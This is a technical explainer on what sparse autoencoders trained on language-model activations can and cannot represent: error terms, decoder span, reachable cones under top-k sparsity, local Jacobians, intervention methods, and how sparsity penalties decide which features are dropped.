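# Which directions of the residual stream a sparse autoencoder can represent

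## What a sparse autoencoder keeps of an activation and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers hope that these directions match things the model represents, such as a language, a topic, or whether a noun is singular. They test this by changing a direction's weight in the sum and observing what the model does. The sum almost never equals the original activation exactly, and what researchers can learn from such an experiment depends a good deal on how they treat the remainder.

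A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of d numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that it gives a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096, so an activation h is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space.

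Inspecting a network one unit at a time is of limited use, because a single unit often responds to unrelated things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks and left open how much of it carries over to real ones. If language models do use superposition, no set of d coordinates can give every feature its own axis. A decomposition then needs more than d directions and a rule that allows only a few of them at a time. An SAE is an attempt to learn such a decomposition from data.

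The directions an SAE learns may not be the model's own features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) calls an entry of the SAE's code a "latent" because it has not yet been shown to be a feature.

### Encoder, decoder and error term

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations, here with the error term added:

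z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = Dec(z) = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

e = h − ĥ

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec from the activation h, multiplies by a matrix W_enc with m rows, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets nearly all entries to zero on any one token. The result is the code z, which consists of m non-negative numbers called latents. The decoder multiplies each decoder direction dᵢ by its latent zᵢ, sums the results and adds b_dec back to get the reconstruction ĥ. The error term e is the difference between h and ĥ, so h = ĥ + e holds exactly on every token.

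Each latent has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, that determines when it switches on, and a decoder vector, dᵢ, along which it contributes to the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions. Only the decoder directions determine what an SAE can express.

The number of latents, m, is the SAE's width. The number active on a token is its L0, or k, which some designs fix and others control only on average. An SAE is undercomplete if m is smaller than d and overcomplete if m is larger. *Modern Dimension Reduction* (2021) recommends undercomplete autoencoders for most applications, because autoencoders are usually meant to compress and a narrow middle layer forces them to. Interpretability researchers mostly use overcomplete SAEs. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with 32,768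 and 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, or 8 and 32 times d.

An SAE can have fewer usable latents than its width suggests, because some latents never fire. The largest SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which Shi and colleagues count roughly 12 million as live. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. At layer 16, their SAEs had 32,768 latents for 4,096 dimensions, but only 3.1% of the latents ever fired. That left about 1,000 working directions, so the nominally overcomplete SAEs were undercomplete in practice.

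*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that an overcomplete decoder, which has more columns than rows, allows many codes for the same activation, so some further principle has to pick one. For example, suppose a plane has three decoder directions pointing east, north and north-east. The point one step east and one step north can be reached by adding the east and north directions or by using a single latent on the north-east direction. A sparsity rule selects the single latent. Reconstruction cannot show whether the model itself represents that point as one thing or two.

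Training minimises the squared length of e, and the designs differ in how they keep the code sparse:

- With ReLU and an L1 penalty, σ turns negative numbers into zero, and the training loss adds λ times the sum of the latents, which pushes weak activations down to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero; its variant BatchTopK makes the cut across a whole batch, so that k holds only on average.
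- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, outputs zero below it and leaves larger values alone, while the loss penalises the number of active latents.

An L1 penalty adds to the error term because it pushes activations down even for latents that should be on, an effect known as shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a single latent whose correct value is 1 and a penalty coefficient of λ = 1. Minimising (1 − z)² + z gives z = 1/2, so the SAE returns half of the activation even though its decoder direction is correct. Their Gated SAE avoids most of this shrinkage by deciding whether a latent is on separately from estimating its size, and penalising only the decision.

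The encoder also adds errors, because it computes the code in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. Zhang and colleagues keep the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and recompute the weights by non-negative least squares. The refitted code reconstructs the activation at least as well as the encoder's, so a large error term does not prove that the decoder lacks a direction. The decoder may contain the direction, but the encoder may have given it the wrong weight or not activated its latent.

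### Explained variance

The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance, which is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E stands for the average over tokens and h̄ for the mean activation. (Definitions vary a little. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator, so a constant offset in the reconstruction costs nothing.)

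A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared components along any d perpendicular directions. The FVU is therefore an average of the fraction of variance left unexplained along each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the total variance. An SAE can completely miss a direction with 0.1% of the variance and its FVU will rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the fraction of variance explained into the part along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and the part along everything else. In the middle layers of the models they examined, the first component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The overall score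 is therefore almost useless for judging which directions these SAEs reconstruct well.

The average over tokens similarly hides detail, because a few tokens with very long activation vectors can supply most of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the extreme values occur mainly at the first position of the text. When Delisle and Tan left that position out, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so leaving out the first token does not solve the problem in every model.

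A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first, barely changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's later activations and output used two latents there.

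### Ways of changing an activation

Researchers change the activation and run the remaining layers to find out what the model does with a direction. In the table, h′ is the changed activation, v is any direction, G is a chosen group of latents, and "source" marks values from a different input. P projects a vector onto a chosen subspace, keeping only the part that lies inside that subspace.

| Operation | New activation h′ | Fate of the error term | Possible movement |
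|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | ĥ | lost | by −e, with no choice |
| Error-preserving edit | h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z) | kept | along the decoder directions of the edited latents |
| Ablating a latent | h − zᵢdᵢ | kept | backwards along dᵢ |
| Ablating a latent in a spliced model | ĥ − zᵢdᵢ | lost | by −e, then backwards along dᵢ |
| Ablating a direction | h − (v·h)v | kept except along v | along v |
| Steering | h + αv | kept | along v, which can be any direction |
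| Interchange of latents | h + Σ over G of (zᵢ,source − zᵢ)dᵢ | kept | along the decoder directions in G |
| Interchange of a subspace | h + P(h_source − h) | replaced inside the subspace | anywhere in the subspace |

Splicing tests the reconstruction as a whole. Since ĥ = h − e, any change in the output comes only from deleting the error term e. Delisle and Tan report the damage directly, as the rise in the model's prediction loss. The more common measure is loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define as 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L), where L is the normal loss, L_SAE the loss after splicing and L_zero the loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation can raise the loss so much that the denominator becomes very large, and a reconstruction that does real harm still scores close to 100%. Other researchers use the average activation instead of zero, and their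 scores are not comparable with those that use zero.

The error-preserving edit avoids this damage. In Dec(z′) − Dec(z), the constant b_dec and the contributions of all unchanged latents cancel, leaving only the decoder directions of the edited latents. Jin and colleagues multiply a set of latents by a factor α, which shifts the activation by (α − 1) times the summed contributions of those latents. The construction is designed so that an edit that changes no latent, such as scaling by α = 1, changes nothing in the model. Scaling cannot switch on a latent that is off, so the experimenter has to set it to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen do this when they compute e, change the latent, decode and add e back, which is equivalent to adding Dec(z′) − Dec(z) to the activation.

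z′ need not be a code that the encoder could produce. In a vision model, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) allows negative scaling factors, which reverse the direction of the latent's contribution. Encoding h′ again may not return z′ either, because the shift can switch other latents on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) splits every change in an activation into three parts: the decoded change from latents active both before and after, the decoded change from latents that switch on or off, and the change in the error term. On one set of SAEs, the part from switching latents was a median of 1.56 times as long as the whole change, so the other parts must have cancelled some of it. "Kept" in the table therefore means that the experimenter adds the old e back at that layer. Later layers receive h′ as a single vector, not as a separate code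 and error.

Ablation sets a quantity to zero, or to its average, to see what the model loses. Setting a latent to zero subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation, but other active latents may have decoder directions that overlap with dᵢ, and the error term may also have a component along dᵢ. These contributions stay in h′, whereas ablating the direction dᵢ itself removes them. The result also depends on whether the experimenter edits the original activation or a spliced one. Delisle and Tan measure a latent's importance by ablating it in the spliced model and comparing the result with the same model with all latents intact, so the error term is absent from both runs.

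Zhao treats ablation as evidence that a latent is necessary for a behaviour on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that a direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour in a given context. The steering direction v may be a decoder direction, in which case steering is an error-preserving edit that adds α to one latent, or it may come from a source other than an SAE. A good label for a latent provides neither kind of evidence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes a latent's association with a concept from its effect on the output when ablated, and finds that a stronger association does not always come with a larger effect.

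An interchange intervention replaces some of a model's internal values with values it produced on another input. Zhang and colleagues apply it to sentences in which a distracting noun stands between subject and verb. For example, they take a group of latents from a sentence with a plural subject, put them into the matching singular sentence, and check whether "are" is now more probable than "is". When they swapped 12 latents in Llama-3.1-8B, the verb form that fit the sentence the latents came from was the more probable one on 175 of 304 inputs. The receiving sentence kept its other latents and its error term.

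Activations can also be exchanged without an SAE. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about a variable in the model's computation, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The hypothesis predicts what the model should output if that variable took its value from another input. DAS holds the model fixed and uses gradient descent to find a subspace in which swapping activations gives the predicted outputs. The version in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns only the few perpendicular directions that span the subspace.

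Unlike an exchange of latents, DAS can move information that no latent carries, because h_source − h includes the difference between the two error terms as well as the difference between the two reconstructions. An exchange of latents, like any other edit of the code, moves the activation only along decoder directions. Which directions can an SAE express, given its width and the small number of latents it can use at once? And what can an experiment limited to those directions show about a model that computes with h rather than ĥ?

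## The set of vectors an SAE can output

How tightly the decoder directions limit an SAE depends on how many of them may enter the sum at once, and on whether one asks about all inputs or about small changes to a single one. When researchers say that an SAE "can represent" a direction, they may have any of these sets in mind:

- The decoder span contains all weighted sums of decoder directions, with weights of either sign and no limit on how many are non-zero.
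- The reachable set contains the vectors that the SAE can output with at most k latents active, none of them negative.
- The local subspace belongs to a single activation. It contains the directions in which the reconstruction moves when that activation changes slightly.

In a typical overcomplete SAE, the decoder directions span the whole activation space, but the set of vectors the SAE can output has zero volume. The local subspace, spanned by the decoder directions active on a given input, covers a few per cent of the dimensions.

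### The decoder span

The span is a flat subspace. Its dimension, the number of independent directions in it, is at most m and at most d. In an undercomplete SAE the span therefore leaves out at least d − m perpendicular directions. Let u be one of them, a vector of length one at right angles to every dᵢ. Then

u·ĥ = u·b_dec + z₁(u·d₁) + … + zₘ(u·dₘ) = u·b_dec

because every product u·dᵢ is zero. The reconstruction has the same component along u on every token, and whatever varies along u in the activation ends up in the error term. A better encoder or a larger k cannot change this. In the OpenVLA SAEs of Jin and colleagues, with their roughly 1,000 working latents, the reconstructions were therefore constant along about 3,000 perpendicular directions.

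In *Sparse Linear Representation*, Jeong and Kim (2009) judge a set of directions by the unit vector that its weighted sums approximate least well. With fewer than d directions, some unit vector is perpendicular to all of them. Its best approximation is zero, so the worst-case squared error is 1, the vector's entire squared length. This worst case need not occur in practice. If the activations varied in only m directions, an undercomplete SAE could reconstruct them perfectly. A later experiment tests how much the loss affects a real model, using a dictionary half the size of the activation space.

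An overcomplete SAE has enough decoder directions to span the whole space, and almost any arrangement of them does so. They would fail to if they all lay in one plane, for example, but random directions span the space with probability one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that an SAE can reconstruct an activation only if the activation lies in the decoder's span. Practically every activation meets this condition in an overcomplete SAE, so meeting it tells us very little. Even when a direction is in the span, it can be hard to represent. If every decoder direction is nearly perpendicular to it, moving along it takes very large weights, whose effects in other directions have to cancel.

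### The reachable set

Overcomplete SAEs are restricted mainly by sparsity. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the TopK encoder as a projection: it replaces the encoder's raw scores with the nearest code that has no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. Passing all such codes through the decoder gives the reachable set

R = { b_dec + Σ over S of zᵢdᵢ : zᵢ ≥ 0, S has at most k members }

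where S is the set of active latents. If S has one member, these sums form a ray that starts at b_dec and runs along the latent's decoder direction. Two members give a flat wedge between two rays, and k members give a cone of dimension at most k. The reachable set is the union of the cones for all possible choices of S.

*Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) studies the same construction with weights of either sign. That construction gives a union of at most "m choose k" subspaces, where "m choose k" is the number of ways to pick k directions out of m. Requiring non-negative weights reduces each subspace to a cone. If the k directions are perpendicular, the cone fills 1/2ᵏ of the subspace.

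For example, Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has d = 2,304. An SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 70 has about 7 × 10¹⁹⁴ possible sets of active latents, but each set gives a cone of at most 70 dimensions, about 3% of the total. A k of 70 is realistic, since Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs on this model with L0 between 80 and 320, or 3.5% to 14% of the dimensions.

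A cone with fewer than d dimensions has no volume in d-dimensional space, just as a plane has no volume in three dimensions. A finite number of such cones together also has no volume. Almost every activation therefore has a non-zero error term, even if the SAE is overcomplete and its encoder is perfect.

Unlike the span, the reachable set is not closed under addition. The sum of two reachable vectors (measured from b_dec) may need 2k latents, more than the SAE can use at once. An SAE may thus be able to reconstruct two patterns separately but fail when both occur on the same token.

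The shape of the set depends on the SAE's design. A JumpReLU latent is either zero or above its threshold, so the SAE's cones lack the region where an active latent would contribute only a little. Some TopK SAEs omit the ReLU, including those in Mendoza-Smith (2026), *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Their latents could in principle be negative, though the trained SAEs almost never select a negative one. Designs that control only the average L0 have no hard cap on the number of active latents. They can use more latents on difficult tokens than on easy ones, so k only describes where their outputs usually lie.

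A wider dictionary adds more cones of the same dimension. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit for concepts in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask whether some group of latents is active together on exactly those inputs. In a TopK SAE, such a group can have at most k members, however wide the dictionary is. A latent with a positive score can also be inactive because k others score higher, which they call rank interference.

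### Why thin cones can lie close to activations

A set with zero volume can still come close to every point. Fletcher and colleagues illustrate this with lines through the centre of a plane. Three lines leave large gaps, while a hundred nearly cover the plane, even though their total area is zero. The same holds for the rays of an SAE with k = 1. With three evenly spaced rays, a point midway between two of them is 60° from the nearest, and its best reconstruction leaves out 75% of its squared length. With a hundred evenly spaced rays, no point is more than 1.8° from the nearest, and the best reconstruction leaves out at most 0.1%.

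Jeong and Kim extend this to more dimensions and more terms. Their method takes the direction closest to the vector, subtracts it, and approximates the remainder with the same directions, scaled down. If one round reduces the squared error to a fraction D, k rounds reduce it to Dᵏ. All the weights can be positive, so the argument also covers non-negative latents. If the number of directions grows at any exponential rate with d, every vector has a good sparse approximation that uses a slowly growing number of terms.

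SAEs are nowhere near that size. Fletcher and colleagues derive a limit for vectors of pure Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. No dictionary of m directions, however well chosen, can approximate such vectors with k terms and leave less than this fraction of the variance unexplained:

J^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) · (1 − k/d), where J = "m choose k"

For d = 2,304, m = 16,384 and k = 70, the formula gives 58%, so the 10¹⁹⁴ cones are very far from filling the space. Lowering the limit to 10% while keeping k = 70 would require more than 10¹⁶ latents.

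Trained SAEs do better than this because activations are not pure noise. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents. By the formula, a dictionary of that size with k = 160 can explain at most 74% of the variance of pure noise. Their JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160 explains 85% of the variance of the real activations. The comparison is approximate because 160 is only the average number of active latents in a JumpReLU SAE, but it suggests that the activations have structure that a dictionary can capture. That structure need not consist of sparse features, since a few directions with very high variance, like those that Delisle and Tan found in other models, would also raise the score.

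The explained variance therefore also depends on where the cones lie. Korznikov and colleagues trained a version with fixed random decoder directions and a learned encoder. It had the same number of latents and the same L0, and so as many cones of the same dimension, but it explained only 58% of the variance. A third version could adjust its decoder directions as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows an angle of up to about 37°. This version explained 79%, so fairly modest adjustments produced most of the gain over fixed random directions.

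The cones can lie close to the data without following the directions that generated it. In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues made 100-dimensional vectors, each by adding up an average of 20 out of 3,200 true directions. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so neither the width nor k caused the failure.

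Two different codes with at most k active latents cannot give the same output if any 2k decoder directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes from a limited number of measurements, and Mendoza-Smith proves a version of it for SAEs with a special decoder. It guarantees a unique code only for a given decoder and an exact reconstruction. If some error is acceptable, many codes may fit about equally well. Jeong and Kim consider having many codes desirable in approximation, where no code is the true one and a good dictionary should offer several alternatives. For an interpretability researcher it is a problem, because a small error does not show that the active latents are the right ones.

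### The local subspace

The reachable set describes all possible outputs, but an experimenter may want to know how the reconstruction responds when one activation changes a little. Suppose the change is too small to switch any latent on or off. Writing wᵢ for the encoder vector of latent i and bᵢ for its encoder bias, the reconstruction is

ĥ = b_dec + Σ over S of (wᵢ·(h − b_dec) + bᵢ)dᵢ

with the same active set S before and after the change. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs all have this form. Activation space splits into regions, one for each active set, and inside a region the SAE is a fixed matrix plus a constant. Replacing h with h + δ and subtracting the old reconstruction gives

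change in ĥ = Σ over S of (wᵢ·δ)dᵢ = W_dec,S W_enc,S δ

Here W_dec,S contains only the decoder columns of the active latents, and W_enc,S only their encoder rows. Their product is the Jacobian, the matrix that turns a small change δ in the input into the change in the output. The result depends on δ only through the products wᵢ·δ, of which there are at most k, so the Jacobian's rank (the dimension of the set of its outputs) is at most k. Budd and colleagues give the rank as the number of active latents, but it is lower if the active latents' encoder vectors, or their decoder directions, are linearly dependent.

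The set of outputs is the local subspace, which lies inside the span of the active decoder directions. The encoder vectors, however, determine which changes to the input affect the reconstruction. If a change δ is perpendicular to the encoder vectors of all active latents, the reconstruction stays the same and the error term changes by δ. With d = 2,304 and k = 70, at least 2,234 independent directions have this property. For a change in a random direction, on average about 3% of its squared length lies in the span of the 70 encoder vectors.

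In an overcomplete SAE, the undetected directions depend on which latents are active, so a change that doesn't affect the reconstruction on one token may affect it on another. An undercomplete SAE, by contrast, loses the directions outside the span on every input.

The k active directions are not the best k directions for the activations in a region. Budd and colleagues work out that an autoencoder free to choose separate directions for each region would do best with the principal components of the activations there, the directions in which those activations vary most. An SAE has to take its directions from one list shared by all regions, which makes its reconstructions less accurate but allows a latent to keep its meaning from one region to the next. On 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAEs had a lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's mean, but a higher error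 than adding one principal component per cluster to those means.

At the border between two regions, the formula no longer applies. A ReLU latent grows from zero as it switches on, so the reconstruction changes direction there but does not jump. In a JumpReLU SAE, the reconstruction jumps by the latent's threshold times its decoder direction. In a TopK SAE, one latent replaces another with the same score t, and the reconstruction jumps by t times the difference between their decoder directions. Two real inputs often lie in different regions, which is why latents that switched on or off accounted for so much of the change in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The rank argument applies to small perturbations and gradients, and it does not limit the difference between the reconstructions of two sentences to k dimensions.

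### An example in the plane

A small example shows that an SAE's reachable set can be smaller than its decoder span. Let d = 2, and let the SAE have three latents with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−1, −1)/√2. The encoder vectors equal the decoder directions, all biases are zero, and TopK followed by ReLU keeps one latent, so k = 1. The reachable set consists of three rays, although the decoder directions span the whole plane.

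For the activation h = (1, 0.5), the encoder's scores are 1, 0.5 and about −1.06. Only one latent can be active, so the SAE keeps latent 1, which has the highest score. This gives ĥ = (1, 0) and e = (0, 0.5). The error term e accounts for 20% of the activation's squared length and points exactly along d₂, even though d₂ is in the dictionary.

If the second coordinate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reconstruction is still (1, 0) and the error grows to (0, 0.6). The Jacobian at this point keeps the first coordinate of a change in the input and deletes the second, so the local subspace is the line along d₁. The reconstruction stays at (1, 0) until the second coordinate passes 1, when latent 2 replaces latent 1 as the active latent and the output jumps to (0, 1).

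With k = 2, latents 1 and 2 are both active on the original activation, so the reconstruction is (1, 0.5) and the error is zero. Every point of the plane lies in a wedge between two neighbouring rays, so the SAE can now output any point in the plane. Without d₃, it could output only points with no negative coordinate, since the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ can't be negative.

The encoder can fail to reconstruct a point in this set. The point (1, −0.5) equals 1.5d₁ + 0.71d₃, so it is reachable with k = 2. The encoder's scores for it are 1, −0.5 and about −0.35, so only latent 1 is active and the output is (1, 0). Latent 3 is needed to correct an overshoot along d₁, which a single pass through the encoder cannot account for.

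Orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that Mendoza-Smith uses in place of the encoder, can find an exact code for the point (1, −0.5). It adds one direction at a time and recomputes all the weights after each step. The version that looks for the largest positive match picks d₁ first, which leaves (0, −0.5). Of the remaining directions, only d₃ has a positive dot product with this vector, so the search adds it next. Recomputing the weights gives 1.5 for d₁ and 0.71 for d₃, with no error. In larger dictionaries the method can still miss the best code, because finding the closest reachable vector is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

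Editing a latent can change the activation without changing the SAE's reconstruction of it. In the earlier example with k = 1 and h = (1, 0.5), an experimenter could raise latent 2 from 0 to 0.3 and add the resulting change, 0.3d₂, to the activation. The rest of the model would then receive (1, 0.8). The edited code has two active latents, which the encoder cannot produce with k = 1, but the decoder can still add them up. Encoding the edited activation gives the original code again, with latent 2 at zero.

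Ablating latent 2 on the same activation has no effect. The latent is already zero, so ablating it subtracts nothing and the activation keeps its component of 0.5 along d₂. The result therefore does not show whether the model uses that direction.

### What each set limits in an experiment

An edit to the code that keeps the error term can change the activation only within the decoder span. This is a serious restriction in an undercomplete SAE, but it hardly matters in an overcomplete one, where almost any steering vector is a weighted sum of decoder directions. It therefore means little that some edit could reproduce a given steering vector. The main limit in an overcomplete SAE is the number of latents that the experimenter changes. The exchange of 12 latents in Llama-3.1-8B described above could move the activation in at most 12 of 4,096 dimensions. If the latents have to stay non-negative,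 an edit can push the activation forward along any decoder direction, but backwards only until the latent reaches zero.

When an SAE is spliced into a model, the model receives only the reconstruction, so the relevant limit is the reachable set. A direction may be missing from the reconstruction because it lies outside the span, because other latents have taken all k places, or because the encoder missed a code that would have included it. More latents would help in the first case if the SAE is undercomplete, a larger k in the second, and a better search in the third. A researcher cannot tell which remedy to try just from a drop in the model's performance after splicing.

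The local subspace matters when researchers use latents to measure the effect of a small change elsewhere in the model, or when they follow gradients through the SAE. If the active latents stay the same, the activation may still have moved in any of at least d − k directions, and later layers respond to that movement too. Tracking only the latents leaves out this effect. Keeping the error term in the calculation restores the total effect but does not break it down into interpreted directions. How much this matters depends on which directions get one of the k places, which training determines.

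## Which directions are dropped when only a few latents may be active

Training reduces an SAE's reconstruction error, and most designs also penalise active latents. Whether a direction gets its own latent therefore depends on how much that latent would lower the training loss.

### The gain from one latent

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the activation, always in the same direction, and nothing else on the token overlaps with it. With one latent z on this direction and an L1 penalty, the loss is

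(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is at most λ/2, the best choice is z = 0, and the feature stays entirely in the error term even if the dictionary contains its direction. Otherwise the loss falls from a², its value at z = 0, to λa − λ²/4. The gain is the difference between the two:

a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

A feature that occurs on a fraction p of tokens has an average gain of p(a − λ/2)². If features do not overlap and each needs only one latent, an SAE with m latents has the lowest loss when it represents the m features with the largest average gains.

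The penalty can reverse the order of the features. The table compares three invented features. The last column is for a JumpReLU SAE, whose penalty is a fixed λ per active latent and does not shrink the latent's activation, so the gain is p(a² − λ) when a² is larger than λ.

| Feature | Share of tokens | Size a | Gain without a penalty | Gain with L1, λ = 1 | Gain with a price of 1 per active latent |
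|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and large | 0.1% | 6 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Occasional and medium | 1% | 2 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Common and small | 50% | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |

An SAE with room for one latent would represent the common, small feature if there were no penalty, but either penalty would make it represent the rare, large feature and leave the common one in the error term.

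Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyze the case where all features have size 1. In their model, a latent reconstructs its feature exactly and incurs a penalty of λ, so the gain is p(1 − λ), and as SAEs get wider, they learn features from most to least frequent. Including shrinkage changes the gain to p(1 − λ/2)² but not the order. Michaud et al. note that Anthropic's researchers found roughly this order in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

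Whether an SAE drops a direction depends on the feature's size as well as its frequency. When Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations to test SAEs, they rescaled all features to the same average length because they expected that an SAE would otherwise treat the small ones as noise.

Zhao points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features always appear together, with sizes 3 and 4. Two latents would reconstruct them with a total activation of 7. A single latent pointing along their sum would need an activation of only 5, so its L1 penalty is lower, and it uses one active latent instead of two. The SAE then reconstructs both features perfectly but has no latent that an experimenter could use to change one without changing the other.

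### Competition for k places

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to push z below a, so it can reconstruct any feature it selects at full size. If the features on a token are perpendicular and the encoder's scores equal their sizes, keeping the k largest also minimises the reconstruction error. A feature's average gain is then a² times the fraction of tokens on which it is present and among the k largest. The common, small feature in the table would have the largest average gain of the three if it were always selected when present. If k larger features were present on every token where it appears, its gain would be zero, and keeping a decoder direction for it would not reduce the training loss.

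The same feature can also be represented on one token and dropped on another. Shi and colleagues note that a fixed number of active latents gives every input the same sparsity, however much structure it contains. The autoencoder therefore uses spare latents for small details when few features are present, but can leave even fairly large features in the error term when many are. BatchTopK, which fixes k only on average, reduces this problem.

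*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares TopK and L1 SAEs on a toy network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network represents only 22 of them well, and an SAE can hardly recover the other 10 from its activations. The SAEs had 128 latents, so width did not limit recovery. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. With about 4 latents active, TopK recovered all 22 features in each of three runs, while L1 recovered 77% on average. With a weaker L1 penalty and about 15 active latents, L1 recovery fell to 15%. TopK also recovered fewer features when more latents were active. So although a larger k lets an SAE use more directions on each token, it also makes it easier to reconstruct activations with the wrong ones.

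In some language models, nearly all the latents active on a token can be partly aligned with a single direction. Delisle and Tan studied massive activations, the extreme values that a few coordinates take on certain tokens. These values give the first principal component its large share of the variance. In three of their models, SAEs with k = 64 had about 63 active latents on such tokens that were partly aligned with that component (a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01).

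One latent would be enough for the component itself, but TopK does not favour that solution over using two. If two decoder directions lie 60° to either side of the component and each latent has an activation of 1, their sideways parts cancel and they sum to a vector of length 1 along the component. A single latent pointing along the component produces the same vector with a total activation of 1 instead of 2, so an L1 penalty favours it. The TopK loss is zero in both cases if the second latent is not needed for another feature. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error hardly changed.

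They also removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error in all other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The places freed among the active latents on extreme tokens cannot explain all of this improvement, since about 84% of it in GPT-2 came from ordinary tokens.

### An analogy from rate-distortion theory

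A small direction can still be important. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect compression, gives a simple example of small components being dropped. Suppose a signal consists of independent Gaussian components, and we want to describe it in as few bits as possible for a given total squared error. The best allocation is called reverse water-filling, and it uses a variance threshold θ, the water level. A component with variance σ² above θ gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits, which reduces its error variance to θ. A component with variance below θ gets no bits, so its whole variance becomes error.

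Now suppose the rest of the system adds the components up with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 3 to produce an output. With a water level of 0.5, the figures are:

| Variance of component | Bits | Error variance | Weight in output | Contribution to output variance | Contribution to output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
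| Total: 11.1 | 2.66 | 1.1 | | 1.09 | 0.95 |

The description keeps 90% of the signal's variance but loses most of the output, with an error variance of 0.95 out of 1.09. The allocation of bits is already optimal for squared error in the signal, so a better compressor would not help unless it had a different objective. Dividing the same 2.66 bits according to each component's effect on the output would reduce the output error to about 0.18. Training an SAE on the model's output instead of on reconstruction follows the same idea, and a later section discusses it.

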